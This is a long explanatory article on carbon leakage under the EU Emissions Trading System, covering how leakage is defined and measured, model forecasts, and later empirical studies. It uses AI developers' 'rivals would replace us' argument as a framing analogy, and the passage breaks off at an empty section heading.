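# Carbon leakage forecasts, what later studies found, and AI developers' claims that rivals would replace them

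## What is carbon leakage, and how is it measured?

Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions elsewhere caused by a climate policy in one area. If a government charges its cement plants for the carbon dioxide they emit, their costs rise, and builders may import some of their cement from a country without the charge. Global emissions then fall by less than domestic emissions. By 2001 economists were estimating leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for only 37 industrialised countries.

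The subject has been disputed ever since, partly because it affects who pays. The European Union gives factories a large share of their emission permits for free, officially because of the risk of leakage. Modellers and consultants working for industry forecast substantial leakage. Most researchers who later examined trade in manufactured goods found little, though some found leakage in investment and electricity trade.

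### How emissions trading works

Much of the evidence comes from one policy, the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as a "cap and trade" system. The cap limits the total greenhouse gases that power stations, factories and other regulated operators may emit, and it falls every year. Each allowance under the cap lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Companies report their emissions annually and surrender enough allowances to match, and those that fall short pay heavy fines. A company that emits less than it expected can sell its spare allowances, and a company that emits more has to buy them. The resulting market price is the carbon price. A firm gains by cutting emissions when cutting a tonne costs less than that price, so the cap fixes total emissions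 while trading determines which firms reduce theirs.

Companies now buy about 57% of their allowances at auction and receive the other 43% free, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, a guide to the system for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Regulators once based free allocation on past emissions, so the dirtiest plants received the most. Since 2013 they have multiplied each plant's output by a benchmark, which is the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of plants. Suppose the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, and a plant makes 1,000 tonnes while emitting 800 tonnes of CO2. It receives up to 700 free allowances and must buy at least 100 more.

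The share of the benchmark a plant receives depends on whether its sector is on the carbon leakage list, which names the sectors the Commission judges at risk. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from an international forum of governments with carbon markets, sets out the rules. Between 2013 and 2020, a listed sector got 100% of its benchmark, while the share for an unlisted one fell from 80% to 30%. A sector could qualify if carbon costs exceeded 30% of the value it added, if its trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 30% of its market, or if the two figures exceeded 5% and 10% respectively. The current list, for 2021 to 2030, uses a single score, trade intensity multiplied by emissions intensity.

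These criteria measure exposure rather than leakage. In *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* (2014), a report for the British government, the consultancy Vivid Economics accepted that the criteria might screen out sectors with little at stake. But it argued that finding the leakage rate also requires knowing how hard foreign firms compete and how much carbon their plants emit per unit of output.

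Free allowances also protect firms less directly than one might expect. A firm that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. In theory, as Cameron and Baudry (2022) point out in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, each tonne emitted therefore costs the firm the same whether it bought the allowance or not, and it should make the same decisions about cutting emissions. A firm that reasoned this way might raise its prices and lose customers to foreign rivals even though it received its allowances for free. A rule that ties allowances to production changes this calculation. Under the present rules, regulators adjust a plant's allocation when its output rises or falls by 15% or more, so a company that moves production abroad loses allowances too. Cameron and Baudry add that firms do seem to behave differently when they have to buy allowances at auction,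 perhaps because the total bill affects where and whether they invest.

### Phases and prices

The system has run in four phases, and for most of its first twelve years the carbon price was low.

Phase 1 (2005–2007) was a pilot in which governments gave away nearly all the allowances and set their national caps from estimates. Cameron and Baudry write that most governments, to protect national interests, overestimated how many allowances their producers needed. Regulated plants emitted about 2.0 billion tonnes in 2005, while allocations averaged 2.2 billion a year. Firms could not carry the surplus into the next phase, and by 2007 the price had fallen to zero.

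In phase 2 (2008–2012), governments lowered the cap but still gave away about 90% of the allowances. The financial crisis then cut industrial output, which reduced demand for allowances. Companies could also meet their obligations with international credits earned or bought from emission-cutting projects in developing countries, and they used credits for about 1.06 billion tonnes. Cameron and Baudry conclude that compliance in these two phases was too cheap to create any real risk of leakage.

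Phase 3 (2013–2020) introduced a single EU-wide cap and made auctioning the default way to allocate allowances. Most power generators had to buy theirs, while manufacturers still received many for free. The allowance price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80 a tonne.

Phase 4 runs from 2021 to 2030, and its cap is meant to bring emissions in the regulated sectors 62% below their 2005 level. The price of allowances averaged about €74 in 2025 and reached about €86 that December, the highest since August 2023 according to S&P Global (2025). ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reported in *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) that the price fell 29% in three months early in 2026.

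In Phase 4 the EU has also started to replace free allocation in some sectors with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen will pay for the emissions from producing their goods, and EU producers of the same goods will lose their free allowances in steps between 2026 and 2034. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to extend that phase-out to 2038. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) valued the free allowances allocated since 2013 at around €255 billion, nearly as much as the system had raised in revenue.

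### The leakage rate

The standard measure is a ratio. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave it in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007):

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside the area ÷ reduction in emissions inside it

At 0% the whole domestic cut counts for the climate. At 100% the policy achieves nothing globally, and above 100% it raises world emissions.

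Where the domestic cut comes from lower production, the ratio splits into two parts. One is the replacement rate, the share of the withheld output that others in fact supply; Vivid Economics and others call it output leakage. The other is the harm ratio, the harm done by a unit of replacement output divided by the harm done by a unit of the original. For carbon the harm ratio is simply the emissions per tonne of the foreign product divided by the emissions per tonne of the domestic one. So:

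leakage rate = replacement rate × harm ratio

For example, a carbon price might lead a plant to make 100 fewer tonnes of cement. The plant emitted 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, so emissions inside the area fall by 70 tonnes. Foreign plants sell 30 tonnes more cement, and builders use 70 tonnes less, so the replacement rate is 30%. The foreign plants emit 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, so emissions abroad rise by 27 tonnes. The leakage rate is 27/70, or about 39%. This equals the replacement rate multiplied by the ratio of foreign to domestic emissions per tonne: 0.30 × (0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.39.

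The table keeps the domestic plant as it is and changes the foreign side.

| Extra foreign output | Foreign CO2 per tonne of cement | Replacement rate | Harm ratio | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 t | 0.5 t | 30% | 0.71 | 21% |
| 30 t | 0.9 t | 30% | 1.29 | 39% |
| 100 t | 0.7 t | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 80 t | 0.9 t | 80% | 1.29 | 103% |
| 100 t | 0.9 t | 100% | 1.29 | 129% |

With the dirtier foreign plants, leakage passes 100% once they replace more than about 78% of the lost output, so the policy can raise global emissions even without full replacement. If cleaner plants replaced all of the lost output, global emissions would still fall. Leakage also depends on which domestic plants lose business. Vivid Economics found cases in which a few small, carbon-intensive EU plants lost the most market share, which lowered the leakage estimate.

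The two-part formula leaves out the cuts firms can make without producing less, by burning a cleaner fuel or changing the process. These cuts don't reduce output, so producers elsewhere have nothing to replace. If the cement industry in the example also saved 30 tonnes of CO2 at plants that stayed open, the domestic cut would be 100 tonnes and leakage would drop from 39% to 27%. The IPCC similarly pointed out that leakage across a whole economy is high when most of the savings come from industry moving away, but that countries can get much of their saving from power generation, homes and services, which move far less easily.

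### How emissions move

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a systematic review of 64 studies, defines leakage as a change, positive or negative, in emissions outside the trading system. It distinguishes five channels, the most familiar of which is the loss of sales to foreign factories.

The cement example illustrates the competitiveness channel. A carbon price raises a firm's costs, and the firm either charges more and loses customers or absorbs the cost and earns less. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2018), distinguishes operational leakage, the fast form, in which existing foreign plants take market share, from investment leakage, the slow form, in which companies build their next plant elsewhere. Vivid Economics describe how the first leads to the second. A sector that cannot pass on its costs earns too little to invest,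 and its capacity declines over the long term. Because a kiln or a blast furnace lasts for decades, trade figures could change little for years while new investment was going abroad.

Leakage through the energy channel occurs when a large region burns less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices for these fuels and leads people elsewhere to burn more of them. This can happen even if no factory moves. In one model of Kyoto-style limits that the IPCC reviewed, this was the main cause of leakage. A cement or steel company can report what it has lost to importers, but those losses don't measure how much extra coal a power station on another continent has burned.

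The spread of cleaner technology reduces leakage. A carbon price gives firms a reason to develop cleaner processes, and firms in countries without a carbon price may then adopt them because they save fuel or have become cheap. Suppose that, in the cement example, foreign producers copied a better kiln and saved 40 tonnes of CO2 on their existing output. Their emissions would fall by a net 13 tonnes, for a leakage rate of about −19%. Cameron and Baudry remark that policymakers seldom discuss this channel.

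The income channel follows from the others. Climate policy changes what countries earn from trade, which changes how much their consumers buy. An oil exporter whose revenues fall will probably consume less, and a country that imports cheaper oil may consume more.

Finally, emissions can move within the regulated area, which Chen and colleagues call internal leakage. This happens when the rules cover only some of the firms in a sector. The EU ETS, for example, has applied to combustion plants above a size threshold of 20 megawatts, so output could in principle shift from large plants to small ones. Emissions can also move between regulated firms, because a cement works that closes can sell its unused allowances to another firm, which may then emit the same 70 tonnes. The closure therefore reduces domestic emissions only to the extent that the cap is lowered, and the leakage rate for a whole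 trading system uses the reduction in the cap as its denominator.

### Forecasts and measurements

Researchers estimate leakage in two ways, and much of the argument depends on the difference between them. An ex ante estimate is a forecast of a policy's effect, usually from a model, made without observing the effect. The modeller describes an industry or a whole economy in equations and compares the outcomes with and without a carbon price. This gives a leakage rate directly, because the model includes all emissions inside and outside the area with the carbon price. The rate depends on assumptions such as how readily builders switch to imported cement. In the 25 modelling studies of emissions trading that Chen and colleagues compared, rates range from slightly negative to 90%, and one earlier model that the IPCC reviewed gave as much as 130% under some assumptions.

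An ex post estimate measures a policy's effect using data collected while the policy was in force. This is difficult because nobody can observe the same years without the policy. If cement imports rose by 30 tonnes after the carbon price came in, but a building boom would have drawn in 20 of them anyway, the policy caused only 10 tonnes of replacement. Leakage was then 9/70, about 13%, instead of 39%. Conversely, a recession could hide leakage that did occur. Vivid Economics noted that the EU ETS offers no straightforward natural experiment, and that its effect is hardest to isolate when the allowance price is low.

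Ex post studies also tend to cover one channel at a time, such as imports, foreign subsidiaries or power flows between neighbouring states. A finding of no effect on imports is therefore evidence only about the short-term competitiveness channel.

AI developers make the same kind of claim when they argue that if one of them holds back, rivals will supply what it would have. As with cement, the strength of this claim depends on the replacement rate and the harm ratio. The carbon record is a useful test of such claims because companies with money at stake made public forecasts, and researchers have since had two decades of data to check them against.

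## What did economic models predict?

Economists have forecast carbon leakage mostly with general equilibrium models, which cover the whole economy, and sector models, which cover one or a few industries in more detail. In the literature that Vivid Economics surveyed in 2014, leakage estimates were typically between 5% and 15% in general equilibrium models, but ranged from 0 to 100% in sector models of the cement industry.

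### General equilibrium models

In a general equilibrium model, equations represent the households, governments and industries of many countries, and all prices adjust together until supply equals demand in every market. Modellers start from data for a past year, often from the Global Trade Analysis Project, a database of production, consumption and trade between each pair of countries. One model in the Vivid Economics survey has 112 regions and 57 sectors.

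The modellers then choose elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to prices. One elasticity might set how much less steel builders buy when its price rises 1%, and another how readily a factory replaces coal with better machinery. They set the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces the starting year.

Next, the modellers impose the climate policy. Usually they cap emissions in some countries, perhaps at 20% below what they would otherwise have been, and a computer searches for the carbon price that meets the cap. Other prices change too. Steel becomes more expensive in the capped countries, so buyers there import more of it. The capped countries also burn less coal, which lowers its world price, so other countries burn more. The modellers then compare emissions with and without the cap. The leakage rate is the increase outside the capped countries divided by the reduction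 inside them.

Predicted leakage depends heavily on assumptions about fuel supply. If coal and oil producers keep selling nearly the same amount when prices fall, other countries burn most of the fuel that the capped countries give up. If producers cut output instead, leakage is lower. Carbone, whose own estimates ran from −9% to 28%, noted that many leakage forecasts come from assuming that fuel supply hardly responds to price. Gerlagh and Kuik found that even a small spread of cleaner technology to other countries could make leakage negative.

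According to Chen and colleagues, modellers often assume that capital cannot move between countries, so their models leave out investment leakage.

### The Armington elasticity

The assumption about trade that economists have argued over most is the Armington elasticity, after Paul Armington, who in 1969 proposed treating goods from different countries as different products. A German buyer, on this view, regards German and Turkish cement as similar but not identical, and the elasticity sets how readily the buyer swaps one for the other:

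imports ÷ domestic sales = constant × (domestic price ÷ import price)^elasticity

Suppose buyers use 90 tonnes of domestic cement and 10 tonnes of imports. A carbon price raises the price of domestic cement by 10% relative to imports, and total consumption falls by 2 tonnes. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, imports rise to 11.1 tonnes and domestic sales fall to 86.9, so foreign plants replace about 36% of the lost domestic output. If only the elasticity changes, to 3, imports rise to 12.6 tonnes and domestic sales fall to 85.4, so foreign plants replace about 57%.

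Monjon and Quirion's 2009 forecasts were also sensitive to trade elasticities. With full auctioning of allowances, they forecast a leakage rate of 4.5% when elasticities for cement, aluminium and steel were between 1.5 and 2, and 11.4% when they were between 3 and 5. In *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, Fowlie and Reguant cite a general equilibrium study in which moderate changes to trade elasticities turned leakage from positive to negative.

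Economists estimate these elasticities from past trade, and the estimates disagree. Fowlie and Reguant compared two methods for 22 American industries. The first used differences in transport and trade costs between foreign suppliers. The second, developed earlier with a colleague, used differences between domestic and foreign energy costs. The results were positively correlated, but for basic organic chemicals the first method gave 6.9, while most of the import estimates from the second lay between 3.3 and 5.0. For cement the first method gave −0.6, the opposite sign from every other industry. They also ran close to 200 plausible versions of the energy-cost method, and the size of the response varied substantially between versions.

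The elasticity also combines several largely unrelated things. Demailly and Quirion (2006), in *Leakage from climate policies and border tax adjustment*, complained that it puts product differences, national preferences and transport costs into a single number, which modellers either estimate with difficulty or guess. They also suspected that the standard estimates are too low. If an exporter improves the quality of its goods, its prices and sales may rise together, and a statistician who cannot observe quality will conclude that buyers care little about price.

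### A sector model of cement

Demailly and Quirion thought cement was a good industry to model without the Armington elasticity, because cement is much the same everywhere and its trade is limited mainly by transport costs. They divided the world into 47 producing countries and about 15,500 areas where people use cement. They then calculated the cheapest route from each country to each area, using data on 1,600 seaports, and border crossings placed every 25 kilometres.

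A producer in the model sells in an area at any price that covers its running costs and transport, if it has spare capacity. When capacity runs short, it sells where it earns most. A country adds capacity to serve an area only if it expects the sales to cover construction as well. The model runs year by year to 2030, so factories can burn cleaner fuel, modernise their kilns or use less clinker, the intermediate product whose manufacture causes most of cement's emissions.

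The authors then applied a carbon price of €15 a tonne in the countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol and had binding limits under it. The United States and Australia were therefore excluded. Running costs in the countries with the carbon price rose by about €10 per tonne of cement, or 30%. By 2010 their production was 7.5% lower than without the policy and their emissions 18% lower. Europe's imports rose from 1% to 4% of its consumption, and Canada's from 19% to 26%. The leakage rate was 25% in 2010, 13% in 2020 and 16% in 2030.

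Producers outside the regulated area built very little new capacity to serve it. Their cost advantage covered transport but not the added cost of a new plant, so almost all the extra imports came from spare capacity in plants built for their home markets. In this model, a €15 carbon price therefore draws in some imports but gives firms little reason to move their factories.

In the same year the authors used a revised version of the model to study the EU ETS itself. Demailly and Quirion (2006), in *CO2 abatement, competitiveness and leakage in the European cement industry*, compared two ways of giving out free allowances at a carbon price of €20. Under the method they call grandfathering, a firm's allocation does not depend on how much it currently produces. Under output-based allocation, the firm receives allowances for each tonne of cement it makes. The carbon cost of making one more tonne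 is then:

carbon cost = allowance price × (emissions per tonne − free allowances earned per tonne)

Under grandfathering, a plant that emits 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement faces a cost of €14 for each extra tonne it makes, because it uses up allowances it could have sold. Under output-based allocation covering 90% of past emissions per tonne, the plant earns 0.63 allowances for each tonne it makes, which reduces the cost to €1.40. In the model, EU cement production fell by 15% under grandfathering and leakage was about 50%. Under output-based allocation, production hardly changed and leakage was about 9%.

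Global emissions fell by nearly the same amount with or without output-based allocation. It prevented leakage, but it also kept cement cheap, so customers had little reason to use less, and the cut within the EU was half as large.

Coastal cement producers were much more exposed to imports than inland ones, because shipping a tonne of cement from East Asia to Marseille cost about the same as trucking it from Marseille to Lyon. Under grandfathering, Spain was predicted to lose almost 20% of its production, while landlocked Austria would lose almost nothing.

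Demailly and Quirion thought both versions overstated the effects on trade. In the first, exporters can enter a new market immediately, although in practice they need time to build up distribution. The second omits the ways European cement firms kept imports away, such as occupying port facilities or colluding. They considered the direction of their results robust but asked readers to treat the numbers very cautiously. The first version gave 25% for 2010. The second gave about 50% for 2008 to 2012, using a different group of countries, a somewhat higher carbon price and a different assumption about how firms compete.

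### The 2014 forecasts for British industry

The 2014 Vivid Economics report, written with the consultancy Ecofys, contains some of the highest forecasts that a government has commissioned. It covers about two dozen manufacturing sectors, ten in detail, and tests carbon price gaps of €5, €15, €30 and €50 a tonne between the EU and the rest of the world. The consultants used a sector model in which each firm decides how much to produce in response to its rivals. Their data came from public sources and trade associations.

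In the model, British cement output fell by about half at a gap of €15, and most other sectors in the detailed group lost 5% to 25% of their output. At €50 the British cement and nitrogen fertiliser industries closed altogether, though the consultants warned that the model is unreliable for changes that large. Leakage rates ranged from 10% to 30% for malt and oil refining, and from 75% to 125% for flat steel and cement. For fertilisers the replacement rate was 93%, and foreign plants emitted 19% more per tonne than European ones, so the leakage rate was 111%.

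The high replacement rates follow fairly directly from how the consultants set up the model. They assumed that imports are perfect substitutes for domestic goods, and under perfect competition their formula always gives a replacement rate of 100%. They estimated the strength of competition from recent profit margins, which were thin because Europe was in a slump and plants were competing hard for orders. The consultants acknowledged that data from the middle of an economic cycle would have given somewhat lower rates.

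They also left out abatement, the cuts firms make in emissions per tonne of product, because they had no estimates for individual sectors. In their illustration, a 10% cut in EU firms' emissions per tonne lowered leakage from 125% to 66%.

The forecasts also assumed that no other country had a carbon price and that EU firms received no free allowances. They describe a long-run outcome that might take more than a decade to appear. For all these reasons, Vivid Economics called its estimates upper bounds, and anyone who quotes the 111% figure for fertilisers without that warning is misusing it.

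### The 2026 review

Chen and colleagues tried to make such forecasts comparable. In May 2024 they searched two databases of academic papers, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language articles mentioning both emissions trading and carbon leakage. The searches returned 1,170 and 597 results. After removing duplicates and reading the rest in two rounds, they had 41 ex ante and 38 ex post studies. They then dropped 15 ex post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, leaving 64 studies in all. The ex post findings are mixed, with little leakage in goods trade and more in investment.

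They did not screen the ex ante studies for quality in the same way, because no standard test exists for modelling studies. They searched only for journal articles, so their sample leaves out consultancy reports, including the Vivid Economics one and forecasts that industry paid for.

Of the 41 ex ante studies, 25 reported leakage rates that the authors could compare, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. The authors describe that mean as illustrative and warn against applying it to other trading systems. *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022), which combined forecasts with measurements, similarly put economy-wide leakage at 10% to 30% on average. Caron thought that specific sectors might suffer severely, but that rates of this size do not justify using leakage as an argument against climate policy. Forecasts above 100%, such as the Vivid Economics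 figures for some sectors and the 130% in the IPCC's review, are rare.

To find out why forecasts differ, Chen and colleagues ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis that relates each published estimate to features of the study it came from. They used 217 estimates from the 25 studies. The table shows how much each feature changes the leakage rate when the others are held constant.

| Feature of the forecast | Difference in leakage rate |
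|---|---|
| Policy covers a further 10% of world emissions | about 5 points lower |
| Policy includes a border charge or output-based subsidy | about 9 points lower |
| Study uses a general equilibrium model | about 17 points lower |
| Carbon price is $10 a tonne higher (2007 dollars) | about 2 points lower |

Wider coverage reduces predicted leakage because it leaves fewer countries for production to move to. In one of the studies, adding China to the EU's effort cut predicted leakage through lost competitiveness from 28% to 3%. Another study found that including fuel-exporting countries matters most for the energy channel.

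The 9-point reduction in leakage from protective measures mostly reflects border charges, which the EU is now phasing in for cement and steel. Analyzed separately, border charges lowered leakage by about 8 points and output-based subsidies by 6 to 7, but the subsidy figure was based on few estimates and was not statistically significant.

The carbon price result is odd, since one would expect a higher price to drive more production abroad. Chen and colleagues call the effect close to zero, although at 2 points per $10 it would add up to about 10 points over a $50 difference. They doubt that it is causal. In a general equilibrium model, the modeller usually sets the emissions target and the model calculates the price, so the price also depends on how many countries take part and how easily goods cross borders. A high price may also push firms towards cleaner production, which lowers the leakage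 rate. When Chen and colleagues looked only at the other models, where the modeller usually sets the price directly, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

About 46% of the variation that the regression does not explain comes from differences between studies, and the authors advise caution about all these results.

### Why reviews disagree about model type

Two earlier meta-analyses, by Branger and Quirion in 2014 and by Xie and Rousseau in 2024, found that general equilibrium models give higher leakage rates than other models. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their 2026 review, and they attribute the disagreement to differences in the studies each review included. In the earlier reviews, only about a fifth of the sample came from models other than general equilibrium ones, and those estimates happened to be particularly low. In the 2026 review, these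 other models make up 36% of the studies, and many of them concern energy supply or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage tends to be high.

A general equilibrium model could give a higher or lower leakage rate than a model of one industry. It includes the energy channel, which single-industry models often omit, and this should raise the rate. But it also includes sectors with little leakage, which lower the rate. Suppose a policy cuts emissions by 100 million tonnes, of which 10 million come from cement with a leakage rate of 70%, and 90 million from power stations, homes and services with a rate of 5%. Leakage for the whole economy is 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 million tonnes, or 11.5%. A cement model would give 70% for the same policy, and both figures would be correct.

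The mean of 27% therefore averages estimates of different things. Judging whether a climate policy is worth having requires the economy-wide figure, while deciding which factories to protect requires the figures for individual sectors. The regression can't show how much the energy channel adds, because only two studies in the sample measured it separately, and both covered leakage between regions of one country, with no world fuel market.

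### Auctioning and regional schemes

Some forecasts are high because the modellers assumed full auctioning, in which factories buy every allowance they use. In 2009, Dröge, Grubb and Counsell assumed this with a carbon price of €14, and forecast leakage of 10% on average, with 20% for cement, 21% for aluminium and 39% for steel by 2016. Cambridge Econometrics, a consultancy, made the same assumption in 2010 in a model estimated from past data. It forecast that output in most sectors would fall by less than 1.5%, with leakage generally below 25%. The 2014 forecasts for British industry and Demailly and Quirion's first cement study also left out free allowances. In practice, the EU kept giving free allowances to the sectors on its carbon leakage list, so these studies forecast the effects of a harsher policy than those sectors faced.

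Some models forecast leakage from schemes that cover only part of a country. One model of California's trading system gave a leakage rate of 45%, well above the average. Such rates are plausible because electricity is the same product wherever it comes from, and a utility can buy it from a power station in the next state without paying customs duty or shipping costs, whereas national borders reduce trade considerably. In the meta-regression, however, regional schemes had leakage rates only about 3 percentage points higher than other schemes, with a standard error of 9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

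Daubanes and colleagues modelled policies that shift power generation from coal to gas and estimated leakage of 42%. They added that the American switch to gas had coincided with higher coal exports and more gas production worldwide, which could push total leakage above 100%. Chen and colleagues said most models would not capture this because they don't treat power station fuels as traded goods.

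## What did studies of actual carbon markets find?

Researchers have found little leakage in the EU's trade with the rest of the world, but more in investment abroad, in American electricity trade and in China's regional pilot schemes. They can't observe leakage directly, so they all measured something that should change if emissions were moving, such as cement imports or the number of a company's foreign subsidiaries. These findings are hard to compare with the forecasts because a 5% rise in imports is not the same as a 5% leakage rate.

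### Cement and steel imports

Forecasters had expected some of the worst leakage in cement and steel. One of them, Philippe Quirion, later tested this in Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016), *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries*. They studied the EU's net imports (imports minus exports) of both materials during phases 1 and 2. They had no comparison group, so they relied on changes in the carbon price over time. Using an equation derived from a simple model and two statistical methods, they estimated how net imports depended on demand in Europe, demand elsewhere and the carbon price. Demand at home and abroad explained the trade flows well, and the carbon price had no significant effect. They concluded that there was no evidence of leakage in these sectors, at least in the short run.

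The method can detect buyers switching to foreign cement when allowances become more expensive, but it would miss a company that responded to the carbon price by not replacing a European kiln fifteen years later.

Averaging over eight years can also hide temporary effects. Boutabba and Lardic (2017), in *EU Emissions Trading Scheme, competitiveness and carbon leakage*, studied the same two industries with a method that lets the relationship between the carbon price and trade change over time. In several subperiods a higher carbon price coincided with higher net imports, more so for steel than for cement, but they described the leakage as negligible. Sartor found no leakage for aluminium, and Chen and colleagues cite him among those who think that electricity prices, recessions and swings in demand have affected trade more than the EU ETS has.

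### The carbon in traded goods

Leakage concerns the emissions from making goods, but trade statistics record the goods' value. Several researchers have therefore estimated embodied carbon, which is all the CO2 released in producing a good, including by suppliers. A car's embodied carbon, for example, includes the emissions from making its steel.

Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, calculated the embodied carbon and value of trade flows from the Global Trade Analysis Project, a database that many modellers also use. They combined this with the EU ETS's administrative records and tested whether four measures of the policy's strictness affected net trade or trade between pairs of countries. None of the tests found evidence of leakage. However, the data covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011. The system had not started in 2004, and allowances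 were worth nothing by the end of 2007, so the result depends heavily on 2011.

The main study on the other side is Kuusi and Wang (2022), *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, which uses annual data from 2000 to 2018 for 60 countries and 14 manufacturing industries. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them, and adjusts for anything that affected one country in a given year, one industry in a given year, or one industry's trade between a particular pair of countries. This roughly compares how, say, German imports of Turkish steel and Turkish textiles changed after 2005, when the EU ETS began covering steel production in Germany but not textile production.

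Their main estimate combines two effects by treating a rise in the carbon content of EU imports and a fall in the carbon content of EU exports as the same kind of evidence. On this measure, the EU ETS raised the carbon content of imports by about 12% relative to trade that the system did not affect. They then estimated the two effects separately.

| | Value of trade | CO2 per dollar of goods | Total CO2 content |
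|---|---|---|---|
| Merged estimate | 5% higher | 4% higher | 12% higher |
| Importer's industry in the EU ETS | 1% higher (not significant) | 1% higher | 9% higher |
| Exporter's industry in the EU ETS | 8% lower | 6% lower | 14% lower |

Much of the merged effect comes from exports. A fall in CO2 per dollar of European exports is the intended result of a carbon price, not leakage. The 8% fall in the value of exports could involve leakage if foreign plants took over those customers, but the regression doesn't measure whether they did. The value of imports hardly changed, and their carbon intensity rose by about 1%. Since 1% more goods with 1% more carbon in each would give about 2% more carbon, the estimated 9% increase is hard to explain. Such gaps can arise because the three effects were estimated in separate regressions, but this one is a reason to be careful with the 12% figure.

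Kuusi and Wang also conclude that leakage became stronger in the later phases, but their main estimates don't support this very well. The effect on carbon intensity was about 2% in every phase, and the effect on total carbon content was 13% in phase 2 but slightly negative and not significant in phase 3. For importers alone, the effect on carbon intensity did grow, from 0.4% in phase 1 to 1.7% in phase 3.

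The industries with the largest increases in import value were refined petroleum (about 23%) and non-metallic minerals (about 21%), a group that includes cement. The increase in minerals seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the carbon price didn't affect cement imports. But the two studies measure different things, and Kuusi and Wang warn that their results are harder to interpret at this level of detail. I don't think either paper settles whether the carbon price affects cement imports.

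The published version, Wang and Kuusi (2024), *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, makes more modest claims. It reports "some" leakage through the carbon content of imports and a moderate increase in the total carbon embodied in the EU's trade.

Their method follows an earlier study of the Kyoto Protocol by Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), who used data from 1995 to 2007 and did find leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) reports that Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that countries with Kyoto commitments imported 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them, and that their exports fell by 14%. Countries chose whether to ratify Kyoto, and those that expected their heavy industry to shrink anyway may have found it easier to sign up, a problem that the EU ETS studies mostly avoid.

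Ulmer (2021) tested the effect of free allowances directly, by comparing sectors that only just qualified for them in phase 3 with sectors that had to buy theirs at auction. According to Kuusi and Wang's summary of this working paper, free allocation made no great difference to trade patterns. If that holds up, there was little leakage for the allowances to prevent in sectors near the threshold. The comparison doesn't show what free allowances did for cement and steel, which were far from the threshold.

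### Emissions inside multinational companies

Leakage should be easiest to find among multinationals, since they already own factories outside Europe and can shift production without building anything. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues had data from the Carbon Disclosure Project on where such companies emit. The project is a non-profit that asks listed companies, on behalf of investors, to report their emissions by country or region.

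The sample contained 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned at least one plant in the EU ETS. The other companies formed the comparison group, which was possible because the system exempts plants below certain size thresholds, even within a regulated industry. The study compared how the two groups changed from year to year, a method called difference-in-differences. If the recession reduced both groups' European emissions, for instance, the comparison removes that common change and leaves the part that might be due to regulation.

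They tracked the European share of each company's worldwide emissions. Suppose a company emits 6 million tonnes in Europe and 4 million elsewhere, a share of 60%. If it moves 1 million tonnes out of Europe, the share falls to 50%. If it instead cuts 1 million tonnes in Europe, the share still falls, to about 56%. So a falling share would not prove leakage, but a steady share is fairly good evidence against it.

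The share was steady. Across all companies and in three narrower samples, its yearly change differed between regulated and unregulated companies by less than half a percentage point, and the difference was never statistically significant. It was also not significant for manufacturers as a whole or for those in sectors that the European Commission considered at risk of leakage, where the largest difference was about 0.7 of a percentage point. Companies that operated in countries with weak climate policy did not behave differently either.

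A flat share might just mean that the EU ETS had no effect on anything, so the paper also measured emissions in tonnes. Regulated companies reduced their European emissions by about 8.7% relative to the comparison group, and their emissions outside Europe did not change significantly. The paper's introduction claims that the regulation also led these companies to cut emissions in other countries, but the estimates don't support this. All four estimates for emissions outside Europe are slightly positive.

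The study also estimated how much leakage its data could have missed. It took the largest fall in the European share that could not be statistically rejected, assumed that all of it was relocation, and converted it into tonnes. Dividing this by the total fall in European emissions at the regulated companies between 2008 and 2014 gave between 6% and 14%, depending on the sample. The study concludes that leakage above 14% can be ruled out.

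This is one of the few ex post results that can be compared with a forecast, but it differs slightly from the leakage rate that forecasters calculate because its denominator is the whole fall in the companies' European emissions, including anything the recession caused. If the EU ETS caused only half of that fall, the same number of leaked tonnes would give a bound of 28%. On the other hand, treating every fall in the share as relocation makes the bound too high. The bound also leaves out customers that a regulated company loses to a foreign rival, because the rival's emissions are not in the company's accounts.

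Participation in the survey is voluntary and the companies report their own figures. These figures had a correlation of 0.88 with the verified emissions in the EU ETS register. The companies that took part were much larger than those that did not, but the two groups' emissions and revenues changed at similar rates.

The range of carbon prices is a bigger limitation. The allowance price fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013, and within this range the study found no clear sign that higher prices pushed emissions abroad. In one test, a higher price was associated with a lower European share, but only among companies whose foreign operations were in countries with stricter climate policies, the opposite of the pattern expected from leakage. The abstract limits the conclusion to "modest differences in carbon prices".

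### French manufacturers

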